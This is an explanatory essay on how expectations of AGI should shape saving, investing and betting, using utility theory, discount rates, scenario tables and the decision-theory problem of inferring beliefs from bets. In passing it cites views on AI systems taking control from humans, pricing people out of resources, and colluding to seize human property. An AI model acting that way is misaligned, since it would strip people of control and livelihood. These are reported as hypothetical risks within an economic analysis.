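# What Money Is Worth If AGI Comes Soon: Bets, Savings and Investments

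## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some AI developers, researchers and forecasters expect it within years, and some of them think it will change what money is useful for. If they are right, a dollar received after AGI may be worth far less to its owner than a dollar today, or in some circumstances more. This affects which bets about AGI a person should accept, how much to save, whether to borrow, and what to invest in.

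Nate Soares has already acted on such a view. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He still has a 401(k), the tax-favoured retirement account that American employers offer, but he has put nothing into it for about ten years because he expects AI to kill everyone. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported his explanation from a podcast that October. When the host asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, Soares said that was how it looked to him.

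Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, thinks saving for retirement is unnecessary because everyone will be rich. In January 2026 he told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for 10 or 20 years' time, since "it won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his reasoning that AI and robots will raise productivity so much that people can have whatever they want, with or without savings. Most retellings leave out a condition noted in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026), which is that the January remark held only if his predictions about the technology came true. A later post on X, calling saving for the distant future "pointless", carried no such condition. Pavithran also objected that cheap production does not guarantee everyone a share of it, and that it remains unclear how governments would fund the "universal high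 income" Musk proposes.

One man expects nobody to be left to spend the money and the other expects nobody to need it, but both tell people the same thing about pensions. Neither is considering a future in which people survive, lose their jobs and live on whatever they own. Soares said, "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy."

Many people who share one of these expectations don't act this way. They keep paying into their pensions, and they don't bet on AGI either, even though a strong belief that others reject ought to be profitable. Suppose Ann puts the chance of AGI by some date at 50% and Bob puts it at 10%. Ann stakes $100 against Bob's $400. She expects to gain $150 on average by her estimate, and he expects to gain $50 by his, so both should want the bet. If Ann refuses, Bob may conclude that she doesn't believe what she says. But Ann collects only if AGI has arrived. If she expects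 to be dead by then, or so rich that $400 means nothing to her, the bet gives her an even chance of losing $100 and an even chance of winning money that is no use to her. She might therefore refuse whether or not she is sincere, and Bob can't tell which without knowing what a dollar would be worth to her in each future.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy or on human survival is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. It differs from AGI, which is defined by what a system can do. AGI could come years before transformative AI if companies and governments are slow to put a capable system to use, and the value of money depends mostly on transformative AI.

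### Utility and the value of one more dollar

Economists usually analyse choices like Ann's with expected utility. For each option, they give every possible outcome a number for how good it would be for the person (its utility), multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. A rational person picks the option with the highest total. Utility measures how well someone's life goes by her own standards, so twice the money need not mean twice the utility.

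The marginal utility of money is how much one more dollar adds to a person's wellbeing or goals. It is high for someone short on the rent and low for a millionaire. Risk aversion, which economists often write as γ (gamma), measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption, meaning what a person spends on living, rises. If consumption grows by a factor of c, the marginal utility of a dollar shrinks by a factor of c to the power γ. For example, if γ = 2 and AGI makes someone's consumption ten times larger, an extra dollar would be worth one hundredth (1/10²) as much to her as it is now.

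The name comes from how the same number affects choices about gambles. When γ = 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c, counting today's consumption as 1. Today's consumption has a utility of −1, half that has a utility of −2, and ten times that has a utility of −0.1. A coin flip between half and ten times today's consumption has an average utility of −1.05. This is below −1, so a person with γ = 2 turns the gamble down, even though its average payout is more than five times her present consumption. No prize is big enough for her to accept, because the utility of winning is always below zero, which keeps the average below −1. She could sincerely give AGI even odds and still refuse to stake half her standard of living on it.

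The size of γ matters to Musk's argument. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the British finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the most likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25. At that value, a dollar would keep about one eighteenth of its present worth if consumption rose tenfold, and consumption would have to rise about fortyfold to reduce it to a hundredth. The textbook choice of γ = 2 therefore makes the abundance case look somewhat stronger than this estimate does. Any value of γ is a guess for increases this large, since no rich country has seen consumption rise tenfold in a decade.

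These ideas show why Soares and Musk reach the same conclusion. Imagine a person who gives even odds to life going on as usual and to AGI, and who saves a dollar for afterwards. If AGI means death, that dollar is worth on average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5 of what it would be worth in the ordinary future. If AGI means tenfold consumption, and γ = 2, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505. Extinction and abundance therefore reduce the value of saving by almost the same amount. But at even odds, either one only cuts that value by about half, so saving is "pointless" only for someone who is nearly certain of death or abundance.

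### Three reasons to discount future money

People generally count a future dollar for less than a present one, and they do so for three reasons that are easy to run together: they are impatient, they may not be there to spend it, and they may be richer when it comes. Government economists have to put a figure on each. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance on weighing future costs and benefits, uses a version of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

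r = δ + L + γg

Here r is the yearly discount rate after inflation, δ is impatience, L is the risk of catastrophe, and g is the growth of consumption per person. The Treasury writes μ instead of γ. The Treasury's values are 0.5% for δ, 1% for L, 1.0 for γ and 2% for g, which give a rate of 3.5% a year.

Impatience is the wish to have a good thing sooner when nothing else about it would differ. Some people have a lot of it and some have none, but this is a matter of taste, and no fact about AI bears on how impatient they ought to be. The choice is harder for governments, because they would be impatient on behalf of people not yet born. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has surveyed the arguments on both sides, and the Treasury asks for appraisals that run beyond 50 years to repeat the calculation with δ, the rate of impatience, set to zero.

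L, the chance of not being there, is a belief about the world. The Treasury's 1% a year covers extinction and other risks, such as disruption from natural disasters. At that rate, a dollar keeps about 90% of its value over a decade. Soares's view implies a much larger L. He puts the chance that humanity is gone within ten years above one half, and a chance of exactly one half, spread evenly over the decade, equals about 6.7% a year.

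The discount for being richer later also depends on a belief, in this case about how much consumption will grow. At the Treasury's 2% growth rate, consumption rises by about 22% in ten years, and with γ = 1 that makes a dollar received then worth about 18% less. If consumption rose tenfold in the same ten years, the dollar would be worth 90% less. γ is itself a fact about the person, much as impatience is, but it only multiplies growth, so for someone who expects no growth this term is zero whatever her γ.

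So even a perfectly patient person can have good grounds to discount the 2040s steeply. Calling Soares short-sighted misses his argument. Evidence that AI will be safe or will arrive late would answer it.

How the risk of catastrophe affects the discount rate depends on whether the saver survives. Freeman and Groom recommend subtracting half a percentage point from the rate for rare economic disasters, whereas the Treasury's L adds to it. In the disasters they consider, people survive but are poor, which is when they most need savings. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Similarly, some people expect capital to matter more after AGI because wages may disappear.

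The discount for being richer also has a limit. The Treasury discounts health benefits at only 1.5% a year because it leaves out income growth, since an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. Abundance would make a dollar less valuable to the extent that the dollar buys things people then have plenty of. The argument weakens if the dollar can still buy something scarce.

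### When forecasters expect AGI

How much a person should change their plans depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasters disagree widely about that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a survey from April and May of that year. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives the median expert roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with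 outstanding records at predicting world events, also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is a higher probability for the next fourteen months than the median panel expert gave for the next thirteen years, even though the system has to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much, so the actual chance is lower. It also relies heavily on one estimate, by the evaluation group METR, that progress at the AI company Anthropic is about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. The panel answered half a year before that estimate came out, which may explain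 some of the gap.

Most other figures lie between these two or beyond the panel's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. The large survey of AI researchers that it cites had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. This gap matters to anyone planning their finances around a forecast, because savings and wages respond to adoption.

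Recent experience favours the earlier dates, at least for what AI can do. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054; by Todd's account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This record is a reason to move the panel's date for AGI earlier, and a weaker reason to move the date at which money changes its value.

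The forecasts also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters and shows their predicted dates moving earlier in 2023 and 2024, then later in 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. A saver who had changed her financial plans with each shift would have reversed them twice in three years.

Opinions about what happens after AGI arrives differ as widely as these dates, so two people who expect it in the same year can still disagree completely about whether a dollar will be any use to them then. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without tying it to a year. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which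 about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of the experts and nearly 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

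## What a dollar would be worth in each scenario

Someone can estimate what money will be worth to her after AGI by listing the scenarios she thinks possible and giving each a probability and a dollar weight. The dollar weight, written m, measures how useful an extra dollar would be to her in a scenario. It is the marginal utility of a dollar in that scenario divided by its marginal utility in the ordinary scenario without AGI, so a weight of 1 means a dollar is as useful as it would be without AGI. The average weight is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its probability.

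Five scenarios cover most of what people disagree about. In the first, AGI came late or spread slowly, so little has changed by the date in question. In the second, AI has killed everyone or taken control from humans. In the third, everyone shares in abundance. In the fourth, the economy has grown fast with ownership intact, so people with investments are several times richer. In the fifth, the displacement scenario, AI has replaced most paid work, and people live on what they own or what others give them.

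A tree of yes-or-no questions helps with the probabilities. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether transformative AI arrives within some period (p₁), whether it takes over the main decisions (p₂), whether its goals then conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and, if they don't at first, whether it resists correction when they later go wrong (p₄). Doom, which for them means extinction or permanent disempowerment, has the probability

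p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

An agnostic might answer 50% to every question, which gives a 50% chance of no transformative AI, 25% that it comes without taking over, 19% of doom, and 6% of a takeover that goes well. Growiec and Prettner also illustrate a view on which transformative AI is certain but has only a 30% chance of taking over, which puts doom at about 20%. The chance of extinction is nearly the same in both views, but in the second there is no chance that ordinary life continues and a 70% chance that people stay in charge of an economy that machines could run. Growiec and Prettner measure the welfare of humanity as a whole, so their tree doesn't show whether a given saver would be rich or destitute in that 70%.

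### From consumption to a weight

If a person survives and consumes c times as much as she would have in the ordinary scenario, the weight is m = c^(−γ).

| Consumption compared with the ordinary scenario | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 8 |
| Three times | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Ten times | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A higher γ makes a dollar worth less after abundance and more to anyone who ends up poorer, and the second effect can outweigh the first. If a person is equally likely to have half her ordinary consumption or ten times it, her average consumption is more than five times its ordinary level. But the average dollar weight is 1.05 if γ = 1 and just over 2 if γ = 2. Expecting to be richer on average is therefore no reason to think money will matter less.

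The weight applies to a dollar you have when the scenario happens. A dollar invested today might be worth fifty dollars or nothing by then, so investment returns need a separate estimate. When people say that capital "will matter more" after AGI, they sometimes mean that investments will pay well and sometimes that each dollar will be more useful. Investments can pay well without each dollar becoming more useful.

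### Futures in which money is nearly useless

A worthless-money scenario is any future, catastrophic or abundant, in which an extra dollar is worth about nothing to the person who has it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, an essay on whether asset prices show when investors expect AGI, argues that either kind of future would make a bet on early AGI pointless, because the investor would have no use for the money.

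Nobody disputes that a dollar would be worth nothing after extinction, since there would be no heirs to use it, as there are when one person dies. But people disagree widely about how likely extinction is. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares runs.

Loss of control is less clear-cut, because people might survive it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the blogger beren (2024) expects AI systems to end up with nearly all economic power, but thinks it possible that almost everyone would still live far more richly than today. A dollar would then have a low weight for the same reason as under abundance. But beren also raises the possibility that AI systems will price people out of energy and other resources, in which case a dollar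 could be worth a great deal to somebody trying to keep warm. The weight of zero for this row is exact for extinction, but a rough guess for outcomes people survive.

Abundance lowers the weight only for people who receive a share of it. Governments could ensure that more people do. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, analyse how to tax autonomous AGI systems and assess proposals for taxes on robots and computing power, for sovereign wealth funds, and for windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise to share extreme profits. Payments from such policies would raise a saver's consumption, though the taxes might take some of her savings. For most people the payments would matter more. If a displaced worker lives on half her ordinary consumption and a public dividend restores it to its ordinary level, the weight of a dollar falls from 4 to 1 (with γ =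 2), even if her savings aren't taxed.

### Why capital might matter more

The blogger L Rudolf L thinks the idea that money won't matter after AGI is most likely completely wrong. Today, he argues, money is surprisingly hard to turn into results, because results depend on talented people, who are scarce, hard to recognise and often can't be hired with money alone. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has still achieved far more. AI that can replace labour removes this obstacle, since anyone who can pay for the chips can run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they like.

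The same change takes away the usual ways of getting rich from nothing. A venture capital fund that can launch hundreds of AI-run companies doesn't need human founders. People without capital when this happens have nothing left to sell, so those who hold it keep their advantage. He accepts that a basic income might end material poverty, but he doubts that governments would also equalise wealth, because large falls in inequality have historically come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and pandemics.

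In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why income would shift to owners of capital. At present, they write, a third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, each unit earns less and wages rise. This is one reason capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. If robots can do all the work, additional machines stay useful without additional workers, and capital's share rises towards 100 percent.

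People own capital very unequally. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no shares. So displacement and fast growth with ownership intact may both happen at once, to different people. If γ = 2, a dollar has a weight of 4 for a worker whose consumption halves, and 0.11 for a neighbour whose investments triple his consumption. The argument that capital will matter more is therefore strongest for people who have very little of it. Someone who is already rich needs another reason to expect a high weight, such as a desire for power or rank.

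In one of several replies to L Rudolf L's argument, beren compares people who own capital today with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, but they lost their position within one or two centuries because the new wealth came from factories and railways and mostly went to newcomers. Buying a bit of everything would have been hard then, and it still is, because an index fund leaves out the start-ups where much of the growth happens. Existing owners who lose even 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment will have lost half of it after 69 rounds.

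This argument is about shares of the economy. beren expects well-managed fortunes to still grow quickly in absolute terms, so the argument is bad news for people who save for influence but hardly matters to those who save to live on the proceeds. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also accepts that wages will end, but argues that a small fraction of people will by default keep owning assets that bring in a significant income.

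Another reply is that latecomers could catch up, at least to a comfortable life. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to L Rudolf L, describes a scenario in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later. She would still be far behind anyone who started with a billion, but would have little reason to regret not saving earlier. In this scenario, early savings determine who is richest but have little effect on whether people can cover their living costs. They would matter for living costs if returns were more modest or there were no basic income.

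Redistribution depends on whether governments still answer to their citizens. Astral Codex Ten calls it "pretty likely" that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to reward hard work. L Rudolf L fears that states will lose their reason to care about citizens, since they will no longer need them to run the economy or fight.

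Capital could also leave a country that raises taxes on it. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one raises its tax on capital, he sends all new investment to the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade before he has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100%, it takes one year.

### Whether anyone will honour old claims

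All of this assumes that shares bought in the 2020s will still be honored. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel by the blogger thezvi, lists the assumptions they left unstated, including that people will remain the main owners of capital and that others will respect private property without limit. It quotes Yudkowsky, who compares showing a superintelligence a property claim to waving a card at the sea with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon.

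thezvi argues that giving AI systems property rights of their own would not solve the problem, because they would earn the best returns and come to own almost everything. They might then agree among themselves to take what people had left, as others have often done to rich groups without power. If people stay in control through democratic governments, he expects those governments to tax or confiscate extreme fortunes.

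Small holdings may be safer. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital and even a subsidy for small inheritances, so a government that followed their advice would leave an ordinary pension alone. The most drastic doubts about property concern futures in which people have lost control. The table already gives those futures a weight of zero, so lowering other rows for the same reason would count the same danger twice.

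A saver still faces some risk of expropriation in the displacement scenario. She can allow for it by multiplying a saved dollar's weight by the chance that she keeps her savings. If that chance is one half, a saved dollar with a weight of 4 is worth 2 to her. A dollar she received after the expropriation would be worth at least 4, since she would be poorer without her savings.

### New goods

People have become richer by getting new products as well as more of the old ones, but the formula c^(−γ) treats a tenfold rise in consumption as ten times as much of the same things. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only good is horses. Its members would soon have all the horses they could want, and he doubts that any number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today, who has medicine and telephones. Products like these raise the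 limit on how well off a person can become, but a loaf twice the size of the old one does not, because people could already buy two.

In his model a person spreads her spending evenly over a range of products that cannot replace each other. What matters for marginal utility is then consumption per product. If the range becomes n times as wide, the weight is

m = (c/n)^(−γ)

With γ = 2 and c = 10, the weight is 0.01 if there is nothing new to buy, 0.04 if the range of goods has doubled, and still 1 if the range has also grown tenfold.

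To judge how quickly the product range will grow, Trammell looks at a puzzle in how people save and invest. They give up high returns on shares for the safety of bonds, as if their γ were high, but they save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if it were low. Both choices make sense if they expect more things worth buying later. The term γg in the Ramsey rule then becomes γ(g − h), where h is the growth rate of the product range. If h is half of g, a person with γ = 2 saves as though γ were 1, and tenfold consumption gives a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Trammell doesn't insist on this explanation, since habit and rivalry with the neighbours could produce the same pattern. The explanation implies that an estimate of γ taken from how people save already allows for new goods arriving at the usual pace, so anyone filling in the table should correct it only if she expects AI to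 change that pace.

The economist Nicholas Decker goes further in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). He suggests that if goods become much better but their prices stay the same, a future dollar will bring more utility than a present one, so people who expect AGI should save more. This doesn't follow if better goods are equivalent to more of the same goods. Suppose everything becomes twice as good at the same price. A dollar then buys the equivalent of twice as much, but with γ = 2 each unit adds only a quarter as much utility as before, so the dollar brings half as much utility. Decker's conclusion holds only if γ is below 1 or the better goods do something new.

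Trammell thinks new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it. In his 2023 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he argues that standard growth models exaggerate how far people will turn away from consumption as they get richer. An expensive treatment that added decades of healthy life could still break the pattern by giving people a strong reason to want money, but a cheap one would not, because nobody would need savings to buy it.

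New goods also make c hard to estimate. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet. The number of quartets grows by 1% a year. People are better off than they would have been with food alone, but they spend more and more of their money on quartets, and measured growth falls towards 1%. So we can't get the formula's c from a forecast that AI will multiply GDP by ten. Some futures with slower measured growth would be better to live in, and a dollar might be worth more or less in them.

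### Goods that stay scarce

People in the quartet economy end up spending their money on whatever is still scarce. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects that after AGI this could include land, energy, minerals, human attention, care, and positional goods, which are valuable because others don't have them. *What will be scarce?* gives Starbucks as an early example. The company tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and is hiring more baristas per store.

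Scarcity only partly protects the value of a dollar, because the price of scarce things rises with everyone's income. If everyone becomes ten times richer and spends the same share of their income on land as before, land costs ten times as much. Someone who cares only about land then ends up with the plot she had before, and an extra dollar buys her a tenth as much land, so its weight is 0.1. Rank works in much the same way, since it takes ten times as many dollars to get ahead of neighbours who are ten times richer. A weight of 0.1 is higher than the 0.01 for plentiful goods when γ = 2, but still far below 1.

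By contrast, someone whose income stays the same while everyone else's rises tenfold can afford only a tenth as much land as before. With γ = 2, each additional unit of land is worth a hundred times as much to her, but a dollar buys a tenth as much of it, so the weight is 10. Scarce goods therefore make money matter most to people left out of the boom, even if their pay never falls. It is uncertain how soon this effect would become significant. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel think that share may stay low for a long time after full automation.

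Some people save in the hope of owning part of space. Astral Codex Ten puts the number of stars in the galaxy at 400 billion, about 50 for every person now alive. thezvi would be content with a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies, and asks what anyone would do with Andromeda. For people who feel as he does, being able to buy stars adds nothing to the value of a dollar. For someone who thinks the hundredth star does as much good as the first, γ is close to zero and extra money stays useful however much she has, as long as others respect her ownership of the stars.

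### Money as a means of changing things

Some people want money mainly for what it can change in the world, so how much they value a dollar in each scenario doesn't depend on their own consumption. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how he could usefully bet on his belief that AGI was near. He gave about a 50% chance that the world would pass the "point of no return" by 2030, after which people trying to make AI go well could no longer affect the outcome. He wrote that money was valuable to him only before that point, so later winnings would be worth approximately nothing to him. He also wondered whether he could bet with something other than money.

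An extra dollar could be worth nothing to him even if he is alive and not rich. The point of no return might come when a company trains a system it can't correct, or when one government gains a lead no one can challenge. For months or years afterward, shops might stay open, wages might arrive as usual, and a hundred dollars might buy the same groceries as before. But if he already has enough to live on, and would have spent an extra hundred dollars on preventing an outcome that nobody can now prevent, the money is worth nothing to him. Economists call preferences like these state-dependent utility, because the same sum is worth more or less depending on which scenario comes about. The formula c^(−γ) can't give a value of zero here, because his consumption hasn't changed.

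L Rudolf L's argument, by contrast, implies that a donor could get far more done with her money after AGI than now, if it can then hire any amount of superhuman labour. That seems right for some purposes. A donor who wants to cure a disease may do well to wait, unless AI cures it without her. The case for waiting is weak if she wants to steer AI itself, because her savings would have to compete with everyone else's capital, which can hire the same labour, and others may already have settled the questions she cares about. A dollar spent while few people are working on the problem faces much less competition.

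The zero also applies only to money for that purpose. Someone who gives to AI safety research and supports two children needs a separate table for each. The weight for research money may be zero in every scenario with AGI, while the weight for money to support the children is 4 in the displacement scenario.

### A completed table

The table below is for a person who lives mostly on her wages, has some investments, and wants money for herself and her family. The probabilities start from the agnostic's answers to Growiec and Prettner's questions. Doom is rounded to 20%, and the futures in which people survive transformative AI share the remaining 30% equally. The table uses γ = 2.

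| Scenario | Probability | Consumption (ordinary = 1) | Dollar weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Extinction or loss of control | 20% | none | 0 | 0 |
| Shared abundance | 10% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Fast growth, ownership intact | 10% | 3 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Displacement | 10% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.400 |
| Average | | | | 0.91 |

She gives even odds to transformative AI and a one-in-five chance to doom, yet a future dollar is still worth about nine tenths of its ordinary value to her. One scenario, with a probability of 10%, offsets almost all of the value that AI otherwise removes from the average. The average is 0.77 if γ = 1.25 and rises above 1 once γ exceeds about 2.3.

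The debate about new and scarce goods hardly affects this result. Raising the weight for shared abundance from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the average from 0.91 to 0.92. The debate would matter a great deal to someone nearly certain of abundance, since that scenario would then have almost all of the probability.

People disagree much more about the probability of extinction. The average is 0.06 with Yudkowsky's 95% and the other rows scaled down in proportion, and 1.14 with LeCun's figure.

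People disagree about how likely displacement is and how poor it would make those displaced. Soares doesn't expect a jobs apocalypse. If she agrees with him and moves the 10% for displacement to shared abundance, the average falls to 0.51. If she moves the 10% for abundance to displacement instead, it rises to 1.31. At the original probabilities, a basic income that restored her ordinary consumption would cut the displacement weight from 4 to 1 and the average to 0.61. A fall to a quarter of her ordinary consumption would raise the weight to 16 and the average to 2.11.

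## Why the odds a person accepts do not reveal what they believe

A saved dollar is there whatever happens, but a bet on AGI pays only in futures where AGI has arrived. What a person will pay for such a bet therefore depends on how useful money will be to her in those futures. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date and nothing otherwise. Ann gives AGI a probability of p, her average dollar weight across the scenarios with AGI is m, and the contract costs q dollars. If AGI arrives, she gains 1 − q dollars, each worth m to her. If it doesn't, she loses q dollars, each worth 1. The contract is worth buying as long as

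pm(1 − q) ≥ (1 − p)q

so the most she will pay is

q = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If p = 50% and m = 0.1, the price is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 cents. Someone who knows only this price, and assumes that a dollar is equally useful to the bettor whether or not AGI comes, will conclude that she gives AGI about a 9% chance.

The formula is simpler when written as odds:

q / (1 − q) = m × p / (1 − p)

Ann will bet at the odds she believes in multiplied by her dollar weight. Bob sees only the product, so he can't separate the two factors without learning p or m in some other way. Bond yields are ambiguous for the same reason. The table shows, for various beliefs and weights, the highest price a person will pay.

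| Probability of AGI | m = 4 | m = 1 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 cents | 10 cents | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| 50% | 80 cents | 50 cents | 9 cents | 1 cent |
| 90% | 97 cents | 90 cents | 47 cents | 8 cents |

A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at 10% and expects money to keep its value will pay 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if AGI comes. Ann will pay 9 cents, and someone who is 90% sure of AGI but gives money after AGI a weight of 0.01 will pay 8. From their bets, Bob would think that all three roughly agree about the chance of AGI.

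Small changes in what a person expects after AGI can greatly change the price they will pay for a contract on it. The wage earner in the completed table above gives transformative AI a 50% probability. Her weights average 0.82 over the scenarios in which it arrives, so she would pay 45 cents for the contract, which is close to her real belief. If she moves the 10% she assigned to displacement to shared abundance, that average falls to 0.03 and she will pay less than 3 cents, even though her probability of transformative AI is still 50%.

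All this holds for a contract too small to make her noticeably richer or poorer. Risk aversion makes her more reluctant as the stakes grow.

### How the problem arose in decision theory

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability between the world wars, measured a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she would bet. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the approach its standard form in 1954. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains that de Finetti's method works only for people who are neutral about risk. Savage's method allows for any degree of risk aversion, but it assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs.

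In a letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann objected to inferring beliefs from bets, using the example of a man whose wife is gravely ill. Savage conceded that "the problem is serious" but put up with it because he had no better approach, as Tsakas (2025) recounts in *Belief identification by proxy*.

Baccelli considers several versions of a case in which Mr Smith, a surgeon, thinks his wife's operation is as likely to kill her as to cure her. She wants his expert opinion, so she has a decision theorist offer him bets. In one version, Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much after her death, so his dollar weight in that event is 0.5. He will pay at most 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if she dies, and the theorist tells Mrs Smith that her husband puts the danger at one in three. In another version, nothing would matter to him after her death. He will pay nothing for the contract,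 and the theorist reports that he is certain she will live.

Baccelli also describes an election expert who expects a particular candidate to win and thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she won by betting on it. Her bets would badly mislead a foreigner who used them as a forecast. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is in the same position.

In one version of the example, Mr Smith would become more cautious about money if his wife died, which he thinks has a 50% chance of happening. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event with a 10% chance in which she lives than on her death. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death. A theorist who inferred his beliefs from these bets would get two different answers about which event he thinks more likely, and so could at least notice that something is wrong. But when the weight is a constant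 such as 0.5 or 0, his bets are consistent and satisfy every one of Savage's assumptions.

Even a complete record of someone's choices wouldn't reveal their beliefs. Tsakas shows that you can replace a person's probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and then rescale the value of money in each state without changing any choice. Karni (1996) argued in *Probabilities and Beliefs* that theorists treated money as equally valuable in every state by tacit convention, since their axioms don't imply it.

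The same problem can arise without grief. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) examines three ways of getting a probability out of an expert: lotteries, promissory notes, and scoring rules, which pay forecasters for accuracy. If the expert has no other stake in the event, she will give her true probability with lotteries, even if the value she places on an extra dollar changes with her wealth. With the other two methods, the payments must also be close to zero. If she does have another stake, all three methods can give the wrong answer. The usual precaution of keeping bets small therefore doesn't work for AGI, because Ann's job and investments already depend on it, whatever the size of the bet.

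Tsakas derives the effect for one common scoring rule. A forecaster who is neutral about risk does best by reporting her true odds multiplied by her dollar weight, as in the formula for bets. If she thinks AGI has a 50% chance and her dollar weight is 0.1, she should report about 9%. Cash prizes for accurate AGI forecasts could therefore make the forecasts less accurate.

Bob can use Ann's price to predict which bets she will take, but if he wants to treat her opinion as evidence about AGI, he can't ignore that her price may not match her belief.

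### Whether the remedies help with AGI

Bets would reveal a person's beliefs if they were paid in something equally valuable to her with or without AGI, but her bets don't show what that is. Suppose Ann gives AGI a 50% chance, values a dollar after AGI at a tenth of a dollar without it, and expects land to cost ten times as much after AGI. A plot of land is then equally valuable to her in both futures. She will pay up to 9 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AGI comes, and up to half a plot for one that pays a plot. An observer who assumes that dollars keep their value infers that she gives AGI a 9% chance, while one who assumes that land does infers 50%, and her bets fit both assumptions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about two currencies, in which the uncertain event was the exchange rate between them.

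So this remedy works only if Bob already knows which good Ann will value equally in both futures, and he can't learn that from her bets. If one of the futures is extinction, no such good exists, so a payment has to come beforehand to be worth anything to her, as in a prepaid bet.

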